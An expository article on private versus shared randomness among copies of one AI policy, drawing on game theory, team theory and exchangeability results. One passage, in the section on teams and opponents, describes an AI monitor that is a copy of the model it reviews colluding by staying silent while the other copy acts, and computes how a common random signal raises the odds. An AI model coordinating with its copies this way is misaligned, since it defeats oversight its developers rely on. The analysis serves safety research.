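# Shared and private randomness among copies of one AI policy

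## Copies of one policy and the two kinds of randomness

Copies of one AI system can use private or shared randomness to make choices that depend on chance. With private randomness, each copy draws its own random number, which no other copy sees. With shared randomness, two or more copies observe the same random signal and act on it. Researchers in game theory and in team theory (the study of decision-makers who share a goal but not their information) drew this distinction long before anyone ran copies of a language model. It matters for AI because developers now run many copies of a single trained model at once, and the copies can behave very differently as a group under the two kinds of randomness even if each copy's individual behavior is the same.

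### Policies and copies

A policy is a fixed rule, such as a trained model, that turns an input into probabilities over actions. The input is everything the rule has to go on at that moment. For a language model that means the text in front of it: instructions, the conversation so far, any documents or search results. An action is whatever the system then does, whether it writes a sentence, runs a command or approves a payment. The policy does not settle on one action. It gives every possible action a probability, and the whole set of probabilities is its output distribution for that input. For a certain payment request, a policy might give 0.97 to approving it, 0.02 to asking a question and 0.01 to rejecting it. Something must then draw one action from that distribution, and most of what follows turns on where the draw comes from. (A language model draws one word-fragment, or token, at a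 time, and a setting called temperature makes the draws more or less spread out.)

Because the rule is fixed, the same input always gets the same distribution, though not always the same action. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the Claude models should behave, their developer Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message, because its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". If the policy gives some answer a probability of 0.01, about ten of the 1,000 will receive it.

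A copy is one running instance of a policy, with its own input and output. By default, copies share little besides the policy. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), a blog commentary on Anthropic's document, points out that instances of a model have separate contexts and no common memory, and that many exist only long enough to finish one subtask, without knowing where it fits in the larger task. Researchers who train teams of simulated agents by trial and error also work with copies. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) reports that agents of the same type in such teams usually all execute one learned policy, which reduces the amount of training data needed and makes it easy to add agents.

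The marginal probability of an action is the chance that a single copy takes it, regardless of what the others do. The joint probability is the chance that several copies take a particular combination of actions. Marginal probabilities alone do not determine joint probabilities, so private and shared randomness can produce the same marginal probabilities but different joint ones.

### The definitions in symbols

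Write π(a | x) for the probability that the policy π gives to action a on input x. Copy 1 receives input x₁ and takes action a₁, and copy 2 receives x₂ and takes a₂. With private randomness, the joint probability is the product of the copies' own probabilities given their inputs:

P(a₁, a₂ | x₁, x₂) = π(a₁ | x₁) × π(a₂ | x₂)

Each additional copy adds another factor to the product. *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (Meshram, 2021) defines private randomness by this product. Game theorists call the same thing a behavioural strategy, which makes a new, independent random draw at every decision.

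With shared randomness, an outside source draws a signal w, every copy reads it, and each copy's action is a function of its input and w:

a₁ = f(x₁, w) and a₂ = f(x₂, w)

The two copies share the function f because they run the same policy. All the randomness is in w, so anyone who knew w and the inputs could predict both actions exactly. In Meshram's slightly broader definition, a coordinator gives each decision-maker a separate piece of a random vector. The pieces may be correlated without being equal, and each decision-maker may have its own function. A single w that everyone reads is a special case.

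A system can also mix the two, with copies that read w and then still draw privately:

P(a₁, a₂ | x₁, x₂) = sum over w of P(w) × π(a₁ | x₁, w) × π(a₂ | x₂, w)

*The Quantum Advantage in Decentralized Control* (Deshpande and Kulkarni, 2022) uses a formula of this form for decision-makers who cannot communicate during play, and *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2026) derives it for trained AI agents. For any one value of w, the copies' actions are independent because only their private draws remain random. Averaged over w, the actions are generally dependent, because copy 1's action carries information about w and therefore about copy 2's action. If w has only one possible value, the sum has a single term and the formula reduces to the private case.

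w must carry no information about the situation in which the copies act. Meshram distinguishes a coordinator, who jointly randomizes the members' actions without knowing what any of them has observed, from a counsellor, who sees all their observations and sends everyone a common message. The counsellor's message also correlates their actions, but it gives them useful information, so a group that does better with a counsellor may owe the gain entirely to that information. Only the coordinator's signal is shared randomness in the sense used here.

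### Two copies and a 1% action

Suppose a policy takes a rare action with probability 0.01 on a certain input, and two copies receive that input. In the private case, each copy rolls its own hundred-sided die and takes the action if it rolls a 1. In the shared case, both copies read a single roll, and both take the action if it is a 1.

| Outcome of one trial | Private draws | Common signal |
|---|---|---|
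| Both copies act | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Exactly one copy acts | 0.0198 | 0 |
| Neither copy acts | 0.9801 | 0.99 |
| A given copy acts (marginal) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Two copies with private draws both act once in 10,000 trials on average, while two copies with a common signal both act once in 100. Either way, the copies take about 200 rare actions over 10,000 trials. Private draws spread these actions over about 199 trials, whereas the common signal produces them in pairs in about 100, so about half as many trials contain any action. Adding copies widens the gap in how often they all act together. Three copies with private draws do so once in a million trials, while three with a common signal still do so once in 100.

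Testing a single copy cannot distinguish these cases if the tester cannot see or set the signal. The die is rolled afresh on every trial in both cases, so one copy's record is a series of independent 1% events, however long it is. A record of both copies distinguishes the cases quickly. The tester waits for copy 1 to act, which takes 100 trials on average, and checks whether copy 2 acted on the same trial. Copy 2 is certain to have acted if the signal is common, but there is only a 1% chance that it acted if the draws are private.

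A common signal can also keep copies from acting together. If one copy acts when the die shows a 1 and the other when it shows a 2, each still acts 1% of the time, but they never act together, and exactly one of them acts in 2% of trials. Copies of one policy that use only the common signal need some difference in their inputs to do this, such as a label reading "A" or "B", because the same function applied to the same input and the same w gives the same action. Lee and colleagues work through a related case in which two agents must choose opposite actions and each should choose either action half the time. Private draws succeed in half the trials, and one shared random bit succeeds in all of them. These agents don't need labels because they have separate rules.

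### Signals, habits and messages

Copies' actions can match without a common random signal if the copies share a deterministic rule, which involves no random draw. Patil and colleagues note the simplest consequence, which is that agents with the same deterministic policy always produce equal outputs when they receive equal observations.

A fixed habit can look random from outside. Suppose a policy flags every request whose number ends in 00. Each copy flags 1% of requests, and two copies that see the same request always agree, so over many requests their record matches the right-hand column of the table. But if both copies receive one particular request repeatedly, the habit produces the same pair of actions on every run, whereas a fresh signal would make them both flag it on about one run in 100. The habit satisfies the product formula for private randomness, with every factor equal to 0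 or 1, so no correlation remains once the inputs are known. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, found language models applying numerical rules of roughly this kind to identifiers in their prompts, and warn that separate agents can each meet a target rate while acting in unison.

A random identifier that every copy reads, and that has no bearing on the task, has the same effect as w. The result is a habit if the identifier counts as a fixed part of the input, and a shared signal if it counts as a draw that changes from trial to trial. Under either description, whoever sets the identifier also controls which choice the copies make.

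Communication during the task is a separate matter. *PACE* (2026), a paper on systems built from several language-model calls, classifies these systems by what each call reads. A series of calls forms one thread if each call reads only the task input and that thread's own earlier outputs. If any call reads another thread's output, the system counts as communicating, even if the call ignores what it read. A common example, described by Anthropic, is an instance of Claude that directs other instances as its subagents and receives their outputs.

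One can test for communication by changing copy 1's input and checking whether copy 2's probabilities change. With a common signal w, they do not change, because w is drawn independently of the copies' inputs. Deshpande and Kulkarni call this property "no-signalling", meaning that an agent's action, given its own observation, does not depend on what the other agents observed. Copies with a common signal can therefore be perfectly correlated without influencing each other. The property fails if copy 2 acts on a message that conveys part of copy 1's input.

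Copies can get a common random signal without communicating by using a shared seed, the starting number from which a computer generates a repeatable sequence of random draws. In the system of Lee and colleagues, all agents reconstruct the same random number from public seed information at each step, then add private noise of their own. They exchange no observations, actions or messages. In the design of Patil and colleagues, agents create shared randomness by communicating. Each agent privately draws a number between 0 and 1 at every step and broadcasts it to the team, and the ranking of the numbers determines which teammates each agent takes into account. When Patil and colleagues trained and tested two such agents on a game that gives a reward only if they choose different actions, the agents succeeded every time.

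These differences matter to anyone who wants copies to act independently. Preventing copies from seeing each other's outputs stops them from exchanging messages, but they still have any seed they already share. Removing the seed doesn't remove a shared habit, because the habit comes from the policy itself.

### Teams, opponents and correlated strategies

A team is a set of players who all receive the same payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for them. Team members may have different information even though they want the same result. An opponent is a player whose interests conflict with the team's. In the standard zero-sum case, the opponent loses exactly what the team gains.

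Copies of one policy do not necessarily form a team. Anthropic envisages one instance of Claude negotiating for one person while another instance negotiates for someone else, which gives the two copies opposed tasks. Whether copies share a payoff depends on what they are trying to achieve, which can differ even when their weights are identical.

A correlated strategy is a probability distribution over a group's joint actions, coordinated by a common signal. The right-hand column of the table is an example, in which both act with probability 0.01 and neither acts with probability 0.99. To carry out the strategy, the group lists the joint actions it wants with their probabilities, uses w to pick one, and has each member perform its own part. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium (1974) adds the requirement that no player gains by departing from its instructions. Members of a team need this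 requirement less, since none of them can gain at the others' expense.

Copies may also end up on the same side against the people who run them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities, lists as a core gap that nobody has verified whether AI overseers are aligned, meaning that they behave as their makers intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "untrusted monitoring" to mean having an AI judge check another model's behaviour while assuming that the judge may itself be misaligned and may choose not to flag what it sees. If the judge is a copy of the model it reviews, a harmful act gets past it only when one copy attempts the act and the other keeps silent. If each does its part 1% of the time, this happens once in 10,000 occasions with private draws and once in 100 with a common signal.

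## Which joint behaviours each kind of randomness allows

Suppose N copies of one policy receive the same input, with no label to tell them apart, and each must either act or hold back. How the group can behave depends on where its randomness comes from.

### Identical copies with identical inputs

With private draws, every copy acts with the same probability p, whatever the others do. The chance that exactly k of the N copies act is given by the binomial formula

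C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N. The single number p settles everything. Two policies with the same marginal probability on this input therefore produce the same group behaviour if their copies draw privately.

With only a common signal, either all N copies act, with probability p, or none does.

With both sources, the signal w sets a probability p(w), and each copy then makes its own draw with that probability:

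P(exactly k of N act) = sum over w of P(w) × C(N, k) × p(w)^k × (1 − p(w))^(N − k)

This is a mixture of independent, identical draws. It includes private draws (w never varies) and the common signal alone (p(w) is always 0 or 1). *Decentralized Exchangeable Stochastic Dynamic Teams in Continuous-time* (Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel, 2024) describes the geometry of the sets of reachable distributions for teams of interchangeable decision-makers. The set of mixtures is convex, so any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in it, because the signal can choose between them. The set for private draws is not convex, because it contains "always act" and "never act" but not their equal average, in which all the copies act with probability one half and otherwise none does. That average needs a common signal.

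### De Finetti's theorem

Swapping two identical copies changes none of these distributions, so they are called exchangeable. In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti proved a converse, which Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024) review in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*. An infinite sequence of yes-or-no variables is exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of independent, identically distributed draws, and only one distribution of p gives that mixture. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage later extended the theorem beyond yes-or-no variables.

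If one could therefore add AI copies indefinitely without disturbing the symmetry, a common signal plus private draws would account for all of the group's behaviour, whatever the real mechanism was. Control theorists apply the theorem to teams in the same way. *Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors* (2025) applies it to the randomized policies of many identical sensors that report to one fusion centre.

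The theorem fails for finite groups. Persi Diaconis gave the standard counterexample, a pair in which exactly one member acts, each with probability 1/2. This pair is exchangeable but is not a mixture. If it were, the average of p(w)² would be 0 because the two members never both act, so p(w) would have to be 0. But the average of (1 − p(w))² would also be 0 because they never both hold back, so p(w) would have to be 1 for the same signals, which is a contradiction.

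An approximate version holds when the observed copies belong to a much larger exchangeable group. Suppose an observer watches k copies out of n. Given how many of the n act, every choice of which ones act is equally likely, so watching k copies is like drawing k balls from an urn of n without replacement. With replacement, the draws would be independent and identically distributed. The two procedures differ only if some ball is drawn twice. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of draws, and each pair matches with probability 1/n, so the chance of a repeat is at most k(k − 1)/(2n).

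Diaconis and David Freedman used this comparison in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) to prove that some mixture gives every event among the k copies a probability within k(k − 1)/2n of the true one. For ten copies out of a thousand, the error is at most 0.045. They also proved a bound proportional to k/n when the number of possible actions is finite. This bound is tighter when k is large and there are few actions.

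Two joint behaviours can look nearly the same in a small sample of copies but differ greatly across the whole group. If exactly one of a thousand copies, chosen at random, acts on each trial, no two copies ever act together. Two independent copies that each act with the same probability of 0.001 would act together about once in a million trials, so an observer of only two copies would need on the order of a million trials to notice the difference. Yet no mixture can reliably make exactly one of the thousand copies act.

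Most symmetric behaviours of a group of three or more copies are out of reach. In *Binomial Mixtures and Finite Exchangeability*, Wood (1992) calculated the probability that a randomly chosen distribution of the number of active copies is a mixture of binomials. If every such distribution is equally likely, the probability is 2/3 for two copies, 3/10 for three and about 2 in 100 million for ten.

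### What identical copies cannot do

Two copies that each act independently with probability p differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 at p = 1/2. A common signal w cannot raise this maximum, because the probability that the copies differ is then an average over w of values that are each at most 1/2.

The same reasoning limits how often exactly one of N copies acts. For a given p the probability is N × p × (1 − p)^(N − 1). This is largest at p = 1/N, where it equals

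(1 − 1/N)^(N − 1)

The limit is 0.44 for three copies and 0.39 for ten, and it falls towards 1/e, or about 0.37, as the group grows. The same limit applies to identical copies that must choose a single leader without communicating. Dividing up work is much harder. If N copies must each pick a different one of N tasks, their best policy is to pick uniformly, which succeeds with probability N!/N^N, or 0.22 for three copies and about 0.0004 for ten.

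For a given marginal probability, two unlabelled copies with the same input also cannot be less likely to both act than they would be with private draws alone. In a mixture, the covariance between two copies' actions (their chance of both acting minus the product of their separate chances) equals the variance of p(w), which is never negative and is zero when all draws are private.

For any single event, some choice of p with private draws does at least as well as any mixture, because a mixture's result is an average of the results for different values of p. A common signal helps when the group must also meet another condition. For example, copies that must always agree can follow a fixed rule, but they need a signal if they must also act half the time.

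Whether these limits matter in a large group depends on the goal. Sanjari and colleagues study costs that depend on each member's own state and action and on the distribution of states and actions across the group. Under their technical conditions, a single policy that every member follows with private draws comes arbitrarily close to the best possible cost as the group grows. For example, if a thousand copies should split evenly and each acts with probability 1/2, the number that act has a standard deviation of only about 16 around a mean of 500. But if the goal is for exactly one copy to act, a large group still fails more than 60% of the time, however large it is.

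### Labels and different inputs

A label gives each copy a different input. Under the rule "act if the label is A, hold back if it is B", two copies labelled A and B behave differently every time without any randomness, but the same copy always acts. N copies can share the job if they are labelled 1 to N and a common signal gives them all the same number, drawn uniformly from that range. The copy with that number acts, so each copy acts with probability 1/N and exactly one acts on every trial.

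Labelled copies can carry out any correlated strategy in this way, so they can produce any joint distribution over their actions. Sanjari and colleagues use the corresponding fact for decision-makers with separate policies, who can produce any joint distribution over their plans by combining common and private randomness.

Labels also let a common signal replace private draws. Anantharam (2025), in *Quantum advantage in decentralized control of POMDPs*, notes that one can give both agents both random seeds, and each ignores the other's. This requires each agent to know which seed is its own. Unlabelled copies of one policy would all use the same seed, so their actions would match.

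| Source of randomness | Same input, no labels | A different label for each copy |
|---|---|---|
| Private draws | Independent, with one shared probability | Independent, with a probability for each label |
| Common signal | All copies act alike | Any joint distribution |
| Both | Mixtures of independent, identical draws | Any joint distribution |

If several copies share a label, the limits still apply among those copies. Suppose five copies are labelled "writer" and five "reviewer". The writers can behave quite differently from the reviewers, but the probability that exactly one writer acts is at most 0.8⁴, or about 41%. *Mean-Field Systems with Heterogeneous Subteams* (2026) develops a de Finetti-type theorem for infinite populations divided into clusters like these, whose members are interchangeable with each other but not with outsiders.

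Other differences between inputs can replace labels, but only if the inputs reliably differ. When two copies receive requests drawn independently from the same pool, the requests are effectively private draws, and the copies still choose different actions at most half the time. This limit no longer applies if a dispatcher never gives two copies the same numbered request.

### One player with several decisions

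Game theorists studied the same question for a single player who must choose several times. With a mixed strategy, the player randomly draws one complete plan at the start and follows it, so one draw determines every decision, much as a common signal does. With a behavioural strategy, the player makes a new draw for each decision.

In 1953 Harold Kuhn proved that mixed and behavioural strategies are equivalent for a player with perfect recall, who remembers everything it has learned and done. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) proves both directions in a more general setting. To turn a mixed strategy into a behavioural one, the player takes each action with the probability that its plan contains that action, given that the plan agrees with everything it remembers doing. Suppose the plan is "left, left" or "right, right" with equal probability. The player tosses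 a coin to choose its first action, remembers that action, and repeats it at the second decision. To turn a behavioural strategy into a mixed one, the player draws an action in advance for each decision it could face and uses these actions as its plan.

Both constructions can fail when the player has imperfect recall, meaning that it forgets something. The coin example fails if the player forgets its first choice. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a penalty shoot-out. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before the kick, having forgotten the first choice, and can score only if the two choices match. If the shooter tosses a fresh coin each time, the choices match half the time. If one draw at the start settles both choices, they always match, and the goalkeeper still doesn't know the direction.

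No behavioural strategy can reproduce that single draw. Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2016) give a similar example in *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games*, where a player should choose a then c, or b then d, each half the time. Suppose the player draws the two choices independently, with a and b each having probability 1/2. Then d must have probability 0 because it must never follow a, and c must have probability 0 because it must never follow b, which is impossible because the player has to choose c or d.

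Copies of a policy fit this framework because each copy lacks the others' memories. Piccione and Rubinstein credit J. R. Isbell (1957) with interpreting a forgetful player as an organization of many agents who share the same interests, act on different occasions and cannot fully communicate. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to software, treating many instances of the same source code as one agent with imperfect recall. One example is a recommendation system that runs separately on many people's phones and tries out content for a day. If the system made a fixed choice, everyone would see the same content and the designers would learn very little, so the designers want each phone to make its own random choice.

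### The absentminded driver

The phones need separate draws because they face the same decision many times. The standard example of such a problem comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver is on a highway with two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

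Suppose he makes a fresh draw at each junction and continues with probability p. He takes the first exit with probability 1 − p, gets home with probability p(1 − p), and reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

0 × (1 − p) + 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

The derivative, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3. With that policy he ends up in the disastrous area a third of the time, at home two ninths of the time and at the motel four ninths of the time. A fair coin earns 1.25.

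Now suppose he draws once at the bar and uses the result at both junctions. If the draw is "exit", he leaves at the first junction and gets 0. If it is "continue", he passes both and gets 1. His expected payoff is p, which is at most 1. He never gets home, because that requires continuing at the first junction and exiting at the second. Two copies of one policy, one at each junction, would have the same problem if they relied only on a common signal. Adding a common signal to fresh draws doesn't help either, because the expected payoff is then an average of values of 4p − 3p², none of which exceeds 4/3. A sign identifying the second exit would raise the payoff to 4, because he could then continue at the first junction and exit at the second.

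Kuhn's other construction fails here. A plan has one entry for each decision the driver can recognize, and he can't tell the two junctions apart, so they share an entry. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness. They prove, following Isbell, that a lone decision-maker can gain from fresh draws only in problems with absentmindedness. A single draw at the start never beats the best fixed plan for a lone decision-maker, because its payoff is an average of the payoffs of fixed plans. The shooter gains from a single draw only because a goalkeeper is trying to guess the direction of the shot.

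Piccione and Rubinstein also thought the example was paradoxical. Under the best policy, a driver who finds himself at a junction is at the first one with probability 0.6. If he then recalculates the best p for the rest of the trip, he gets 1/3 instead of 2/3, though he has learned nothing unexpected. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the considerations at the two stages differ but are consistent.

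The answer depends on what the driver controls at a junction. The recalculation assumes that a new p would apply at the other junction too. If he can change only the choice in front of him, and continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction, then exiting earns 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and continuing earns 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein reach the same conclusion when they treat the driver as a collection of separate selves. All sides agree that 4/3 is the best he can do when he plans at the bar.

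Neither kind of randomness can always replace the other, because the shooter needs one draw that determines both choices and the driver needs a separate draw at each junction.

### Behaviours that no common signal can produce

With labels and a common signal, agents can produce every joint distribution for one fixed set of inputs, but not every joint behaviour when inputs vary and each agent sees only its own. A joint behaviour is then a family of distributions, one for each combination of inputs. A common signal cannot produce every family with the no-signalling property, in which neither agent's action depends on the other's input. Venkat Anantharam and Vivek Borkar proved this in 2007, though they considered the opposite conjecture natural.

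Dhingra and Kulkarni (2024) give the counterexample in *Revisiting Common Randomness, No-signaling and Information Structure in Decentralized Control*. Two agents each see a 0 or a 1, and each answers 0, 1 or 2. For each combination of inputs, three pairs of answers occur with probability 1/3 each.

| Agent 1 sees | Agent 2 sees | Possible answers (agent 1, agent 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) |
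| 1 | 0 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, 2) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 0) |
| 0 | 0 | (0, 2), (1, 1), (2, 0) |

Each agent gives each answer a third of the time in every row, so its answers alone carry no information about what the other agent saw. But a common signal cannot produce this behaviour. Once the signal and any private draws are fixed, each agent has one definite answer for each input. If agent 1 answers 0 when it sees 0, then agent 2 must answer 1 when it sees 1 (third row) and 2 when it sees 0 (fourth row). Agent 1 must therefore answer 1 when it sees 1 (first row). The second row then requires agent 2 to answer 0 when it sees 0, which contradicts the fourth row. Starting from 1 or 2 leads to a similar contradiction, so every value of the signal would produce a forbidden pair for some combination of inputs.

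Dhingra and Kulkarni also construct an example with only two possible answers. It is easiest to read as a test in which the agents should give the same answer unless both see a 1, in which case they should differ. If all four input combinations are equally likely, agents pass at most 3/4 of the time, whatever common signal and private draws they use. The agents in the example pass 5/6 of the time, and again neither agent's answers depend on the other's input.

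Some behaviours of this kind are physically possible without any messages. Anantharam describes a task with nine combinations of inputs. Agents with a common signal must fail on at least one combination, but agents who share pairs of entangled particles and measure their own halves succeed on all nine.

Dhingra and Kulkarni conclude from their two-answer example that the no-signalling property is too weak to establish the absence of communication. They produce the same probabilities with a mediator that sees both inputs before sending out a signal, and also with an ordinary common signal plus occasional messages from one agent to the other. If two copies on conventional computers passed the test reliably more than 3/4 of the time, on random inputs chosen independently of any signal, a common signal could not be the whole explanation. The record would not show whether the copies had exchanged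 messages or relied on a mediator.

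## Copies that play only with each other

A common signal lets a group behave in more ways, but that helps only if one of the new behaviours earns more than the best old one. None does when the team has no opponent and each member may follow a different strategy. Private draws don't help such a team either. This result is part of team theory, which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed from the 1950s on. It doesn't hold when every member has to run the same policy, as copies do.

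### Why a team with separate strategies needs no randomness

Each member of the team observes something about the situation and then acts, and the common payoff depends on the situation and on everyone's actions. Suppose the members draw their actions privately. Hold all strategies except member 1's fixed, and suppose member 1 has observed y. The team's expected payoff is then

sum over actions a of P(member 1 takes a | y) × (expected payoff if member 1 takes a after observing y)

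This is an average of the payoffs of the separate actions, weighted by member 1's probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Member 1 can therefore put all its probability on the action with the largest payoff without lowering the team's expected payoff. Once member 1 has done so for every observation, member 2 does the same with member 1's new rule held fixed, and so on through the team. At the end nobody randomizes, and the expected payoff is at least as high as at the start.

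A common signal w is even easier to remove. Each value of w selects one deterministic plan for the whole team, and the expected payoff is the average over those plans. At least one plan does as well as the average, so the team can agree on it beforehand and ignore w.

Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, give a geometric version of the argument. The joint distributions that a team can reach with a shared signal form a convex set whose corners are the deterministic plans. Expected payoff is linear on that set, so randomizing can't beat the best deterministic plan. They prove this for shared and private randomness in static teams, where no member's action affects what another observes, and for private randomness in dynamic teams, where actions can affect what others observe.

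The no-gain result requires the signal to be independent of the situation. Meshram proves the same result for a coordinator who only mixes the members' actions, and shows that a signal that depends on the environment can help. Suppose two members each see a separate fair coin, and win if both correctly state whether the coins match. A member's own coin gives no clue about whether they match, so no plan wins more than half the time, even with a random number from a coordinator. If a counsellor sees both coins and announces the answer, the members can win every time.

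A team can use randomness to hide information from an opponent. Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) point out in *Dicey Games* that a die is therefore useless to the team if the opponent can also read it. A team that plays alone doesn't need randomness for this purpose.

### One policy for every copy

The linearity argument assumes that only one member's strategy changes, but a developer who adjusts a shared policy changes every copy at once. With N copies, the expected payoff can then be a polynomial of degree N in the policy's probabilities, and such a polynomial can peak at a probability between 0 and 1.

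*Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information* (Sudhakara and Nayyar, 2023) gives several reasons for restricting all agents to the same strategy. Designing one strategy is easier than designing thousands, people would expect a self-driving car company to run the same algorithm in all its cars, and an agent that doesn't know its own number can't follow a strategy written for that number.

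Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, illustrate the difference with two self-driving taxis. One group of passengers needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis choose different destinations and 1 if they choose the same one. If the taxis drive to work with probabilities p and q, the expected payoff is

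1 + p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = 1 + p + q − 2pq

For any fixed q this is a straight line in p, so separate strategies need no coins. One taxi always goes to work, the other always goes home, and they earn 2. But if both taxis run one policy without labels, q must equal p, and the payoff becomes

1 + 2p − 2p²

This curve is 1 at both ends and peaks at 1.5 when p = 1/2, so private coins can raise the taxis' expected payoff by half a point. A common coin alone adds nothing, because both taxis see the same result and drive to the same place, for a payoff of 1. Using both kinds of coin doesn't beat 1.5, since the expected payoff is then an average of points on the same curve.

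Private coins help here because the payoff is higher when the taxis go to different places. In another version, both groups are large and each group needs both taxis, so the payoff is 1 if the taxis go to the same place and 0 otherwise. Private coins do harm in this version because they can send the taxis to different places.

| How the taxis choose | Payoff when they should split up | Payoff when they should stay together |
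|---|---|---|
| One policy, no randomness | 1 | 1 |
| One policy, private fair coins | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| One policy, common coin without labels | 1 | 1 |
| Separate strategies, or one policy with labels | 2 | 1 |

Copies that share a policy sometimes shouldn't try for the best asymmetric outcome. Emmons and colleagues imagine ten robots that get a reward of 1 if all of them choose action a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and nothing otherwise. If each robot chooses privately at random between b and c, exactly one chooses b at most 39% of the time. So the reward for the asymmetric outcome would have to be about 2.6 times the reward for all choosing a before it was worth attempting.

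A shared policy can also make forgetting harmful. Sudhakara and Nayyar consider teams in which each agent has a private state that changes over time. Agents with separate strategies can discard their past states without loss, but agents that must share a strategy may do worse if they discard them. Suppose two copies each start with a random private bit, take a public action based on it, and must then choose different actions in a second round. Both see the pair of first actions, but not who took which. A copy that remembers its bit can tell which first action was its own whenever the two differ, which happens half the time, and the copies can then take different roles. If the first actions match, the copies use private coins, so they succeed 3/4 of the time overall. Copies that have forgotten their bits have identical inputs in the second round, so they succeed at most half the time.

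### Stable against one deviation, unstable against two

If one taxi tosses a fair coin, the expected payoff is 1.5 whatever the other does. When both toss coins, neither can raise the payoff alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Emmons and colleagues prove a more general result for games in which all players receive the same payoff and interchangeable players follow the same strategy. If no small change to the shared strategies raises the payoff, then no single player can raise it by making a change of any size.

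The proof works by contradiction. Suppose one copy could gain by switching to some action, and let every copy shift a probability ε towards that action. The chance that exactly one copy's action changes is proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more change is proportional to ε². For small enough ε, the gain from single changes outweighs any loss from multiple changes. The shared shift would therefore raise the payoff, so the policy wasn't a local optimum.

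Once a shared policy has reached such an optimum, the team's result can improve only if at least two copies are retrained. The theorem also holds approximately when the payoffs differ slightly between players or when training stops a little short of the optimum. However, a shared policy can be a Nash equilibrium without being such an optimum. In the version where both taxis must go to the same place, each taxi flipping a fair coin is a Nash equilibrium, but no shared policy does worse.

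The guarantee covers only changes by one player at a time. If one taxi moves to p = 0.6 and the other to q = 0.4, the payoff in the original game rises from 1.5 to 1.52, and moving further apart raises it further. Emmons and colleagues show that, outside certain degenerate games, such as those in which the random choices make no difference, small joint changes can improve on a locally optimal shared strategy if and only if it is randomized.

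To see how often the best shared strategy is random, they generated 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions, and ran 20 searches on each game. When the payoffs were random, the best strategy found was random in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the size of the game. It was always deterministic in games designed to reward everyone for choosing the same action. The percentages don't describe real tasks, whose payoffs aren't drawn at random, but they suggest that copies without labels often benefit from private randomness even when they face no opponent.

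### Large teams

For the two taxis, private coins recover only half of what labels would add. In a large team the gap can disappear. Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel (2020), in *Optimality of Independently Randomized Symmetric Policies for Exchangeable Stochastic Teams*, give an example in which each member chooses 0 or 1 and the cost is

(share of members choosing 1 − 1/2)²

If members have numbered labels, the odd-numbered ones can make one choice and the even-numbered ones the other, for a loss of zero. With a shared deterministic rule or a common coin, everyone makes the same choice, so the loss is 1/4 regardless of the team's size. If each member flips a private fair coin, the expected loss for N members is 1/(4N), which is 0.125 for two members and 0.00025 for a thousand.

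Their theorem covers teams with infinitely many members, where each member's cost depends continuously on the situation, its own action and the average action. Under further technical conditions, such a team can do as well when every member follows the same policy, using its own private random draws, as it can with any collection of separate strategies.

In the proof, the team randomly assigns its members to the roles in its best plan. The members are interchangeable, so the team does just as well, and its behaviour becomes exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem, this behaviour approaches a mixture of independent, identical draws as the team grows, with a common signal selecting the distribution. Some value of the signal does at least as well as the average, so the team can always use the distribution for that value and drop the signal.

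The best plan for a finite team is generally not symmetric, as in the taxi example, and the shared policy comes close to it only as the team grows.

### Electing a leader

Computer scientists use the term "leader election" for the problem of singling out one member of a group. They usually let the processors communicate over many rounds, which changes what private randomness can achieve. If two identical copies each post a random bit in every round until the bits differ, the chance that they are still tied after t rounds is 1/2^t, or less than 0.1% after ten rounds. Each copy knows which bit it posted, so once the bits differ, they can serve as labels for the copies.

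Without any randomness, identical processors in identical positions stay identical forever. In *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing*, Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker (2021) work out what happens when some processors share a source of random bits. Each processor has access to exactly one source. The processors have no names, run in step and never fail. An election counts as possible if the probability that they have elected a leader approaches 1 as the rounds pass. This probability always approaches either 0 or 1.

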